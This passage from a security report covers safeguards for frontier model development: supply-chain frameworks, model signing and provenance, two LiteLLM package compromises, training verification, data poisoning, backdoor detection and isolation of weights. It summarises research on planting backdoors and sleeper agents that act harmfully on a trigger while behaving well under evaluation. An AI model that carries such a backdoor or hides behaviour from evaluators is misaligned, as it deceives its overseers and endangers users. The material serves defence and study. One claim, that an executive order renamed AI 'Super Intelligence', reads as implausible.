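The SSDF once had more force. An earlier executive order, issued in 2021, led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to make software vendors attest that they followed NIST's guidance. OMB has since withdrawn those rules and now lets each agency judge the risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate* reported that OMB treated the old requirements as unproven and burdensome in a January 2026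 memo. A company that sells an AI system to the government therefore no longer faces a general requirement to attest to the SSDF, though an individual agency may still ask.

NIST published the draft of SSDF version 1.2, by Booth and colleagues, in December 2025 in response to another executive order. The draft adds one practice on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates, which includes releasing updates in stages and being able to undo them. Both would suit a developer that replaces its models every few months. But the practice of protecting software from tampering still covers only code. The tasks on training data and weights remain in the separate AI profile, where a company that reads only the main framework will miss them. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by the end of March 2026, but in mid-April its website still listed version 1.1 as final.

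NIST has also started work on its own overlays of the SP 800-53 catalogue for AI. The project, which began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), has five planned uses. The most relevant here is for AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that it would match controls in the catalogue to the model files and practices in the 2024 profile. That would help turn broad advice into specific measures, and would suit companies that already use the catalogue.

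Progress has been slow. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. It started with predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and produced an annotated outline in January 2026. In October 2026, that outline was still the latest draft listed on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project had by then been renamed COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

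Another NIST project covers the security of whole organisations. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first directly concerns weights and training pipelines. The document was a preliminary draft, open for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft later that year. NIST reported that participants at a January workshop questioned how stable the profile would be over time. This is a fair concern about any detailed guidance on AI. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, which the 2024 profile cites throughout, is already under revision, and the draft that NIST (2026) released in November focuses on AI agents.

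### Data centres that train models

The SSDF covers software development, while other standards cover the buildings, networks and machines that developers use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most common of these other standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards remain a sound foundation but were not designed for AI training, and it identified six main gaps.

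- Internal traffic: ordinary data centres concentrate their defences where traffic enters and leaves. During training, most of the traffic runs between chips inside the building, on networks that have no equivalent inspection points.
- Management systems: each server has a small separate computer that lets administrators control it remotely. An attacker who takes over the management network can spread across the whole cluster.
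- Hardware suppliers: chips, network cards and switches all run built-in software that the developer has to trust. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little power to demand changes.
- Checkpoints: existing standards do too little to protect their integrity and control access to them.
- Detection and response: ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of traffic, and stopping a run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
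- Physical security: outside classified sites, standards rarely recommend enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

The fifth gap makes it hard for security staff to pause a training run. Suppose a cluster costs $1 million a day to run and an alert suggests that someone may have altered a checkpoint. A three-day pause to investigate would cost $3 million, and the alert may be false. If nobody has agreed in advance what evidence justifies a pause, the staff will be under pressure to let the run continue. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore recommends written response plans for weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and sabotaged training runs. It also recommends treating checkpoint stores and management networks as highly sensitive systems, and adapting SP 800-53 with an overlay. The SL5 draft took the overlay approach a month later.

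The think tank compared documents and did not inspect data centres. Its findings show what the standards omit, but some companies may have filled the gaps with their own measures. It also analysed only training, so its analysis, like the AI profile, does not cover the servers that answer customers.

Sorted by how much a developer would have to change, rather than by NIST's labels, the main practices compare as follows.

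| Practice | How it transfers | What it means for a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening programmers' computers | Unchanged | The same measures apply |
| Secure default settings | Unchanged | The same measures apply to the surrounding software |
| Finding the root causes of flaws | Mostly unchanged | Staff may also need to search old training data |
| Least privilege for stored code | With changes | Covers weights and reward models, with indirect access only to weights |
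| Fingerprints and signatures for releases | With changes | They can show that a file is unaltered, but not that its training was sound |
| Records of where components came from | With changes | Must include data, some of it of unknown origin |
| Testing before release | With changes | Staff test again after retraining or adding data |
| Fixing a flaw after release | With changes | May require an older version or costly retraining |
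| Checking training data for poisoning | No counterpart in SSDF 1.1 | New practice in the AI profile |
| Protecting weights as a separate asset | No counterpart in SSDF 1.1 | New task in the AI profile |
| Reading the finished product's source code | No counterpart for weights | Reviewers can read the training code, but not the learned behaviour |

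## Proving where a model came from and that it is unaltered

Thousands of servers load the reference model a few days after staff test it. The developer needs to know that the terabyte each server loads is identical to the one staff tested, a problem that cryptography solves well.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. It is practical with MD5, an older method, and this made the forged Microsoft certificate possible.

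A hash helps only if the person checking the file has the right hash to compare it with. If the developer keeps the hash next to the weights, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace both. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can still change the file, but cannot produce a valid signature for the changed version.

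Attackers then have a reason to steal the private key. Sigstore, a signing system that many open-source projects use, lets people sign without keeping a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and a certificate authority called Fulcio issues a certificate for that identity. The verifier checks the certificate and confirms that the signature appears in a public log called Rekor, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. A company that watches the log can spot signatures in its name that it did not make. But a public log could reveal that an unreleased model exists, so a frontier developer would probably run a private copy of the system.

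### Signing a model

A model usually consists of many files, and signing each one separately would let an attacker mix files from different versions. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format that covers them all with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. For the reference model, the steps might be:

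1. A signing program computes the hash of every file. There might be 200 weight files of 5 gigabytes each, plus the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, which leaves the weights untouched.
4. Before using the weights, each server computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If anything differs, the server does not load the model.

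In the fourth step, a developer can easily make the mistake of checking the files only when they first reach a server, which misses any change made on the disk later. Checking them at every load takes some time. One process hashing 2 gigabytes a second needs more than eight minutes for a terabyte, but 16 such processes in parallel need about half a minute.

The server also has to check who signed the model, since an attacker can put a valid signature on a tampered model under their own name. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* therefore specifies the IBM address expected as the signer of the company's Granite models. An old checkpoint, from before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, may also have a valid signature from the right company, so the server also has to check that the version is the expected one.

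Some companies that publish models have started signing them. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in the OpenSSF format, and IBM has released signatures for Granite models partly to get feedback. The security company HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, two large sites for sharing models, are adopting the format. *Sentry* (2025) describes a research system that authenticates datasets as well as models. Nobody seems to have published how many models are signed or, more importantly, how many users check the signatures. These examples also provide little evidence about closed developers, whose customers never download the weights and so have nothing to verify.

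### Files that run code

Some model files are dangerous to open because loading them can run code that someone else wrote. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker could add a hidden command to a checkpoint to copy the machine's passwords, and the model might still load and work normally.

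Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends the safetensors format for sharing weights. A safetensors file has a header with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and has no place for code. Another format, GGUF, stores descriptive information with the weights and also leaves out executable code.

Converting a model to safetensors removes only the code that runs on loading. Some models need custom code, which comes in separate files and can be just as malicious. The program that reads the format may also have flaws. A backdoor in the weights remains after conversion because the numbers don't change.

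A developer should use both signatures and the safetensors format. A signed pickle file from a compromised machine will pass the signature check and then run the attacker's code, while an unsigned safetensors file won't run code but could contain anybody's weights.

### A record of the training run

A signature on the finished weights does not record what happened before signing. Software makers can record that history using a framework called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It defines provenance as a description of who built a piece of software, by what process and from what inputs. A user compares this description with what she expected, for example that the company's own build system made the package from its public code.

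SLSA's *Build* track has four levels. They apply to software, so the last column below is only an analogy.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | A training run at a similar level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | None | A researcher trains a model and keeps no record |
| L1 | Provenance for the build | Against mistakes and poor documentation | The training script lists its own inputs |
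| L2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Against tampering after the build | The cluster's job system writes and signs the list |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Against tampering during the build | The job system also isolates jobs and keeps the signing key out of their reach |

The difference between L1 and L2 matters for training because, if the researcher's script writes the record, a malicious script can write a false one. The system that runs the job has to write the record independently of the script. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for how a company manages its source code, since a secure build system will still build sabotaged code.

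A useful record for a training run would contain at least:

- Data: the hash of every file, the version of the filtering code, and the proportions and order in which the run used each source.
- Code: the commit, which identifies one exact saved version of the code, and the exact version of every outside package.
- Settings: the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the random seeds, the numerical precision and the number and type of chips.
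- Parent checkpoint: the hash of the weights the run started from, and of any reward model it used.
- Output: the hash of every checkpoint saved, with the names of those who started and approved the job.

Long training runs rarely go to plan. Engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint after a failure, lower the learning rate or skip a problematic batch of data. Each change needs a new entry that points to the checkpoint before it, so the record of one model becomes a chain of perhaps dozens of segments. Keeping this record takes work, but if staff learn in March that someone tampered with a dataset in January, they can follow the chain forward to find every model derived from it.

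A bill of materials is a related document that lists what went into a product, which for a model includes the training datasets, the model it was built from and the software packages. In the GitHub proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that signatures, provenance and bills of materials can all use the same format for signed statements. For now, they are mostly still separate. Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources and hardware among the details they hoped to add to the OpenSSF format later.

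### One package, two attacks

The list of outside packages belongs in the record because training code depends on a lot of software that the developer didn't write. A malicious package runs with the same access as the program that installs it. On a training machine, that access may include the credentials for the checkpoint store.

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs one interface to more than 100 models. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python code. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload two versions that collected passwords and keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the theft to Trivy, a security scanner the project ran on its own code. The update said the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted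 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads.

One victim of this attack on a general-purpose package was Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

A lock file would have protected users. It lists the exact version and hash of each package, so the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and fetched the latest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed versions of its dependencies, was unaffected. The hash matters as well as the version number because someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an existing release. In July 2026, PyPI blocked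 this for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores anything published in the last few days. Three days would have been more than enough here. A cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions for them, and it works only if somebody else finds the malware first.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. The changes included a separate release repository, signed Docker images and short-lived publishing credentials (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, in Korean). All of these were in place on 21 October, when LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version.

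Wang (2026) gives the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. In May someone accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release repository, and pointed the pipeline at malicious code. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

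Approval normally had to come from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, allowing any two engineers to give approval. Keeping the rule would have made the attack harder, though Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it anyway. Revoking the exposed key in May would have prevented the attack, as would applying least privilege by giving the internal tool a token with only the permissions it needed.

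The malicious version stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but Park cautions that automated copies inflate this number. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. These attacks are still happening, and *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November someone hijacked that package and published two versions in about half an hour.

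A signature check would not have helped LiteLLM's users in October, because the signing system worked as designed but signed the wrong code. Model developers face the same danger, because an intruder who controls the training pipeline can use it to put a genuine signature on altered weights.

### Rebuilding the product to check it

Comparing the October package with its public source code exposed the change. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found an extra line in a build file. The line appeared in no public version of the code, and it copied three malicious files into the package.

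Reproducible builds turn this kind of comparison into a routine test. The software maker fixes the versions of its tools and removes accidental differences, such as build timestamps. Anyone who then builds the same source code on another machine should get a bit-for-bit identical file. If the hashes differ, either someone has tampered with one of the builds or the process isn't reproducible. An outsider who rebuilt LiteLLM this way would have produced a package without the malicious files. The test does not depend on the maker's signing key or build machines.

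Repeating a training run with the same data, code and settings usually produces different weights, and therefore a completely different hash, even when nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a chip that keeps three digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of chips combine their results at every step of a training run, and the order can depend on which of them finishes first. The tiny differences this creates affect the next step and grow as training continues.

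To rebuild a model exactly, engineers can force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows training. They would also have to reproduce every restart and use equivalent hardware. The rebuild would cost as much as the original run, which for GPT-4 was reportedly $78 million. An independent rebuilder would also need the data, the code and enough chips, and would then hold a second copy of the weights that could be stolen.

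### Replaying part of a run

A verifier can use less compute by repeating only some of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer save regular checkpoints and record which data it used between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to the saved one, allowing for rounding differences.

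Suppose the reference model's run has 100 segments and the verifier replays five at random. The check takes about 5 percent of the compute used for the original training. If an intruder interfered with 20 segments, the verifier has about a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If the intruder interfered with only one, the chance is 5 percent. The verifier also needs the full checkpoints. At 12 terabytes each, 100 of them take up 1.2 petabytes, and the developer has to guard them all.

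Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a dishonest trainer could exploit the tolerance by inventing checkpoints and adjusting data points so that each replay landed within the permitted distance. Forging the record this way took less computing than real training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) later made forgery harder in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* by having the trainer commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data. Because a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, their methods also let a verifier test whether the reported data was used. The methods caught all the attacks then known from the earlier work.

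*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the borderline cases. A verifier who repeats the training with the same rounding decisions gets identical weights. This worked across three types of NVIDIA chip, but the larger of the two models tested had 117 million parameters. The reference model is more than 8,000 times that size and would train across thousands of chips.

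Most of this research concerns a trainer who lies to an outsider. A developer checking its own training run for intruders has an easier task, because it controls the records and can store them where the training machines cannot change them. Replaying a few segments of the run is probably worth the money for the developer, especially around unexplained restarts. However, a successful replay is weak evidence that nobody made a small, well-placed change, and it shows only that the recorded data and code produced the recorded weights.

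### Three ways to plant the same bias

Suppose three attackers each want the reference model to recommend a particular company's drug. The developer signs the model's weights and has a complete record of its training.

The first attacker breaks into the storage system after training and replaces the checkpoint with one she fine-tuned to favour the drug. When a server computes the file's hashes, they don't match the signed manifest, so the server does not load it. To get the file loaded, she would also need to control the signing process, as LiteLLM's attacker did.

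The second changes the training code, adding a line that gives a higher score to any answer that mentions the drug. If he edits the file on the training machine, the code that runs will differ from the commit that staff approved, and a job system that compares the two can stop the run. But he might submit the line openly among 400 others and get a tired colleague to approve it. The record will then correctly identify a commit that contains the sabotage, and every signature will be valid, so the developer depends on the reviewer to catch the line.

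The third attacker never touches the developer's systems. She fills public websites with pages that praise the drug and waits for the developer to collect them. The developer hashes the pages as they arrive, so it could detect any later change to its copy, but the pages were already biased when it hashed them. The code is clean, the weights match the manifest, and replaying the training produces the same biased model. Whether a few such pages can change a large model is a question about data poisoning that signatures cannot resolve.

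Google similarly notes that the signatures and provenance it recommends cannot rule out malicious intent by the developer. They can prove who produced a model and from which recorded inputs, but they are not evidence that it behaves well. For that, the developer has to examine the data and test the model. If the tests reveal an unusual bias toward one drug, staff can use the provenance record to find the pages responsible and every other model trained on them.

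## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour

The attacker who filled public websites with praise for a drug was using data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Her pages would bias every answer about the drug. A more careful attacker might plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the user's request.

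Ordinary bad data, such as outdated medical advice on the web, isn't written to get past a developer's filters. A model trained on that advice will repeat some of it, but the errors come up in normal use, where staff can find them. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes a backdoor attacker who wants the model to keep its usual behaviour and abilities whenever the trigger is absent.

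### A supply chain that nobody can read

Developers get much of their training data from strangers, just as they get much of their code, but they learn less from checking the data. A software package has a publisher and a version number, and a reviewer can usually work out what a line of code will do by reading it. A web page often has no known author, and a reviewer can't tell how it will affect the model just by reading it, because the effect depends on all the other pages and on the training that follows.

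A stranger can also add text to a web page by leaving a comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation, without posting anything on real sites, to estimate how often such comments would reach a training corpus. About 3.4 percent of the 181,857 crawled pages they scanned had comments. Standard text-extraction software kept 72 percent of the comments they inserted, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters for length, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that an inserted comment would reach the corpus from about 0.13 percent of crawled pages.

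That is a small share, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters they used. The filters remove badly written text, so well-written poison can get through. Text planted through advertisements never reached the training data because the crawler did not save it. The 0.13 percent figure is a rough guide, because other developers' filters may let through more or less, and some sites block automated comments.

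### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent, which made large models look fairly safe. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the reference model would train on 20 trillion tokens. Poisoning 0.1 percent of that would mean planting 20 billion tokens, which few attackers could do.

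Souly's team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the success of an attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in the input.

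The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger by the end of training. Those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

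Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

If 250 documents were enough for the reference model, Graf's estimate implies that an attacker relying on comments would have to try about 190,000 pages. The attacker could automate the posting, but moderators might notice a campaign of that size.

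It is far from certain that 250 documents would be enough. The reference model is 77 times the size of the largest one tested. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues did not give their pre-trained models the fine-tuning that a commercial model gets. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

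### Whether later training removes it

The best-known early evidence on this question came from Anthropic in 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully under evaluation but harmfully when a harmless-looking detail of the context changed, such as the year given in the prompt. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers had introduced it themselves through fine-tuning, a stage that outsiders cannot usually access.

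Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) closed much of that gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data for fine-tuning, preference training (in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer) and practice on automatically scored tasks. They trained an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command the attacker had chosen.

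With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, which could occur in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to slip into the agent's input, the rate was 10.5 percent. The attack also succeeded more often on larger models. With the file path, the rate was 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion.

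However, 0.1 percent was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, still ten times Souly's count, the rare string worked on just 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. They did not test the file path, a much stronger trigger, with so few documents. The number of documents needed to make a model produce gibberish may therefore be far too low to make it perform a precise action.

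Nobody knows whether poisoning a model the size of the reference model takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. If the number is fixed, a state could feasibly plant enough, even if it took 500,000. If it takes 0.1 percent of the corpus, the attacker would have to plant about 100 million documents of the same length.

Clean fine-tuning seems to remove a bias more easily when the bias has no trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, in one case a vaccine maker. With 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning cut the gap to less than 3 points, and larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones.

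Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the examples that taught a model to refuse was enough to plant a backdoor, but clean preference training then deactivated it. Hu's agents kept their backdoor after preference training on data from the same collection. They also trained on clean command-line tasks, which covered the behaviour in question, but this lowered the backdoor's success rate only slightly. A developer would be unwise to rely on later training stages to remove backdoors planted in earlier ones.

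Poisoned fine-tuning data can also be very hard to recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and other models on short answers to everyday prompts. A model with a hidden bias towards, for example, the United Kingdom had written the answers, and the researchers had filtered out every reference to the country that they could detect. The fine-tuned models still came to favour it.

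None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped this. A filter tailored to the exact attack caught less than 6 percent of the poisoned examples. When another model rewrote every answer, the share of GPT-4.1's replies that named the United Kingdom fell only from 50 to 44 percent. In most of these experiments the whole dataset was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poison rather than the number of examples. The finding therefore matters most to a developer that buys an entire dataset from one supplier.

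### Staging and screening outside data

The SL5 draft starts from the assumption that any outside data may be hostile. Its process builds on AC-4, the control in NIST's catalogue that governs where information may flow, and on two of its enhancements. For the reference model's web pages, it would work like this:

1. All the pages arrive in a staging area, on machines physically separate from the developer's internal systems.
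2. Automated detectors examine them for poisoning and other hostile content (AC-4(15)). The same applies to images, audio, video and code, with stricter thresholds for riskier uses such as training.
3. Pages that pass move to the internal systems, while pages that fail go into quarantine.
4. People review the quarantined pages, or a sample of them, before anyone clears or rejects them (AC-4(9)). They also look at cases where the detector was unsure or failed to run properly.

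Thiergart and colleagues also want the developer to keep samples of the attacks it catches and to record which version of the detector examined which data. If a better detector becomes available, staff can then rescan the data that an earlier version passed.

The draft describes the best available defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and leaves open whether reliable detection is possible. It therefore also requires developers to invest in detection research. Staging is still worth having because it ensures that every document goes through the existing checks and that nobody can skip them for convenience.

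Human review under AC-4(9) does not make up for weak detectors. Reviewers see only the data that the software flags or cannot handle, so poisoned data that passes the detector never reaches them.

People could not read everything either. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour, for 2,000 hours a year would get through 40 million tokens. At that rate, reading the reference model's 20 trillion tokens would take 500,000 reviewers a full year, and a team of 100 could read 0.02 percent of them in that time. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of including one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. By contrast, poison that made up 0.1 percent of the corpus would appear in the sample many times.

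Reviewing flagged pages is more realistic if the detectors flag very little. Flagging 0.1 percent of the corpus would leave 20 billion tokens to review, which would take one reader 500 years. This is presumably why the draft allows sampling. Fine-tuning data is much easier to review. If the 50,000 medical answers average 200 tokens each, one person could read them all in three months, but might not notice the poisoned ones. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked harmless, though they did not formally test human reviewers.

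A developer can also reduce its exposure to poisoned data without identifying which data is poisoned. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to find recent additions. These measures lose some useful text, since good answers to technical questions often appear in comments.

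### Can a rare trigger pass every check?

The argument that hidden behaviour can slip through has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Confidence in software comes from inspecting it and testing it.
2. Nobody can inspect a model's weights well enough to find everything it has learned.
3. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs.
4. A behaviour tied to a rare trigger can therefore survive both inspection and testing.

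Companies trust a program partly because of how its maker built it, which signed builds and provenance records are meant to document. If inspection and testing reveal less about a model than about a program, control over how the model is built matters even more.

Researchers have weakened the claim that nobody can usefully inspect weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Backdoored models can leak fragments of their poisoned training data, including the trigger, and they often respond to partial or garbled versions of the trigger. The trigger also produces a recognisable pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token. The scanner extracts memorised text, scores pieces of it against these signs and lists the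 most likely triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported a low rate of false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A trigger that leads to varied output, such as insecure code, is harder to reconstruct.

Other methods give an auditor only clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public copy of a sleeper agent and found phrases close to its trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers remain hard to detect when they change or depend on features of the text rather than fixed words.

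Even researchers who know the trigger can misread what happens inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but those features did not always control the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger that changes the output language. In much of the network, probes still classified the text as English, so a defence that checked those layers for signs of another language would have missed the trigger.

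Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a malicious trainer can backdoor a large class of feedforward networks so that even someone with all the weights cannot detect it. An earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), showed that a trainer can do something similar by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if a verifier confirms that training followed the prescribed method. A developer that replays parts of a run to verify it should therefore also control where the random seeds come from.

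An outsider who can only poison data is less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attacks in which the rule for recognising a trigger enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. He proved that a defender who has the weights can reconstruct any rule planted this way, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender runs the attacker's training procedure on those examples, which can teach the rule to the defender's copy of the model just as it taught the original.

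However, the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko does not address how to discover that a backdoor exists. Still, the provably undetectable backdoors require control over the training process, which is much easier for a developer to guard than the web.

Testing cannot rule out rare bad behaviour. If a developer tries a million typical prompts and sees no bad behaviour, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate on such prompts is below about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still produce about 3,000 bad answers daily. This limit also doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chooses. Ordinary benchmarks don't help either. After pre-training, Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

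Auditors can do better than random testing because they search for problems. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their biased models directly, a judge model reported a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30 percent of evaluations of a clean model. The method did much worse when the bias appeared only in response to a trigger. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours for testing such methods. It found that an AI investigator does not necessarily use a tool well, even when the tool points to the right answer.

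Realistic tests may also catch some triggers by accident. The file path that set off Hu's agents contained a company's name, so it could easily come up in a test on a copy of that company's systems, whereas a rare string almost certainly would not.

The conclusion therefore holds as a claim about what is possible, but not about how likely it is. Simple backdoors with fixed responses are becoming easier to find, at least in small models. For other backdoors, Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring what a deployed agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run the command, so the developer can confine the agent, limit which commands it may use and have a person confirm the risky ones. These measures would not catch the biased drug recommendation, because the harmful answer looks like any other.

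## Isolating the weights and limiting what can leave

To protect the weights from theft, a developer has to control what leaves its systems, as well as screen the data that enters them. It can remove most of the routes between the weights and the outside world, and make the remaining ones so slow that copying a terabyte would take months or years.

### Blocking whatever nobody has approved

Network segmentation divides a company's network into parts with a guarded gateway between them, so an intruder who takes over a recruiter's laptop can't connect directly to the machines that hold the weights.

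A gateway with a default-deny rule blocks every connection except those on an approved list, which applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to a network. This protects better than blocking only known malicious addresses, because an attacker can set up a new address in minutes. For the reference model, the list might allow only prompts from the evaluation server to the machines running the model, and text from those machines back to the server.

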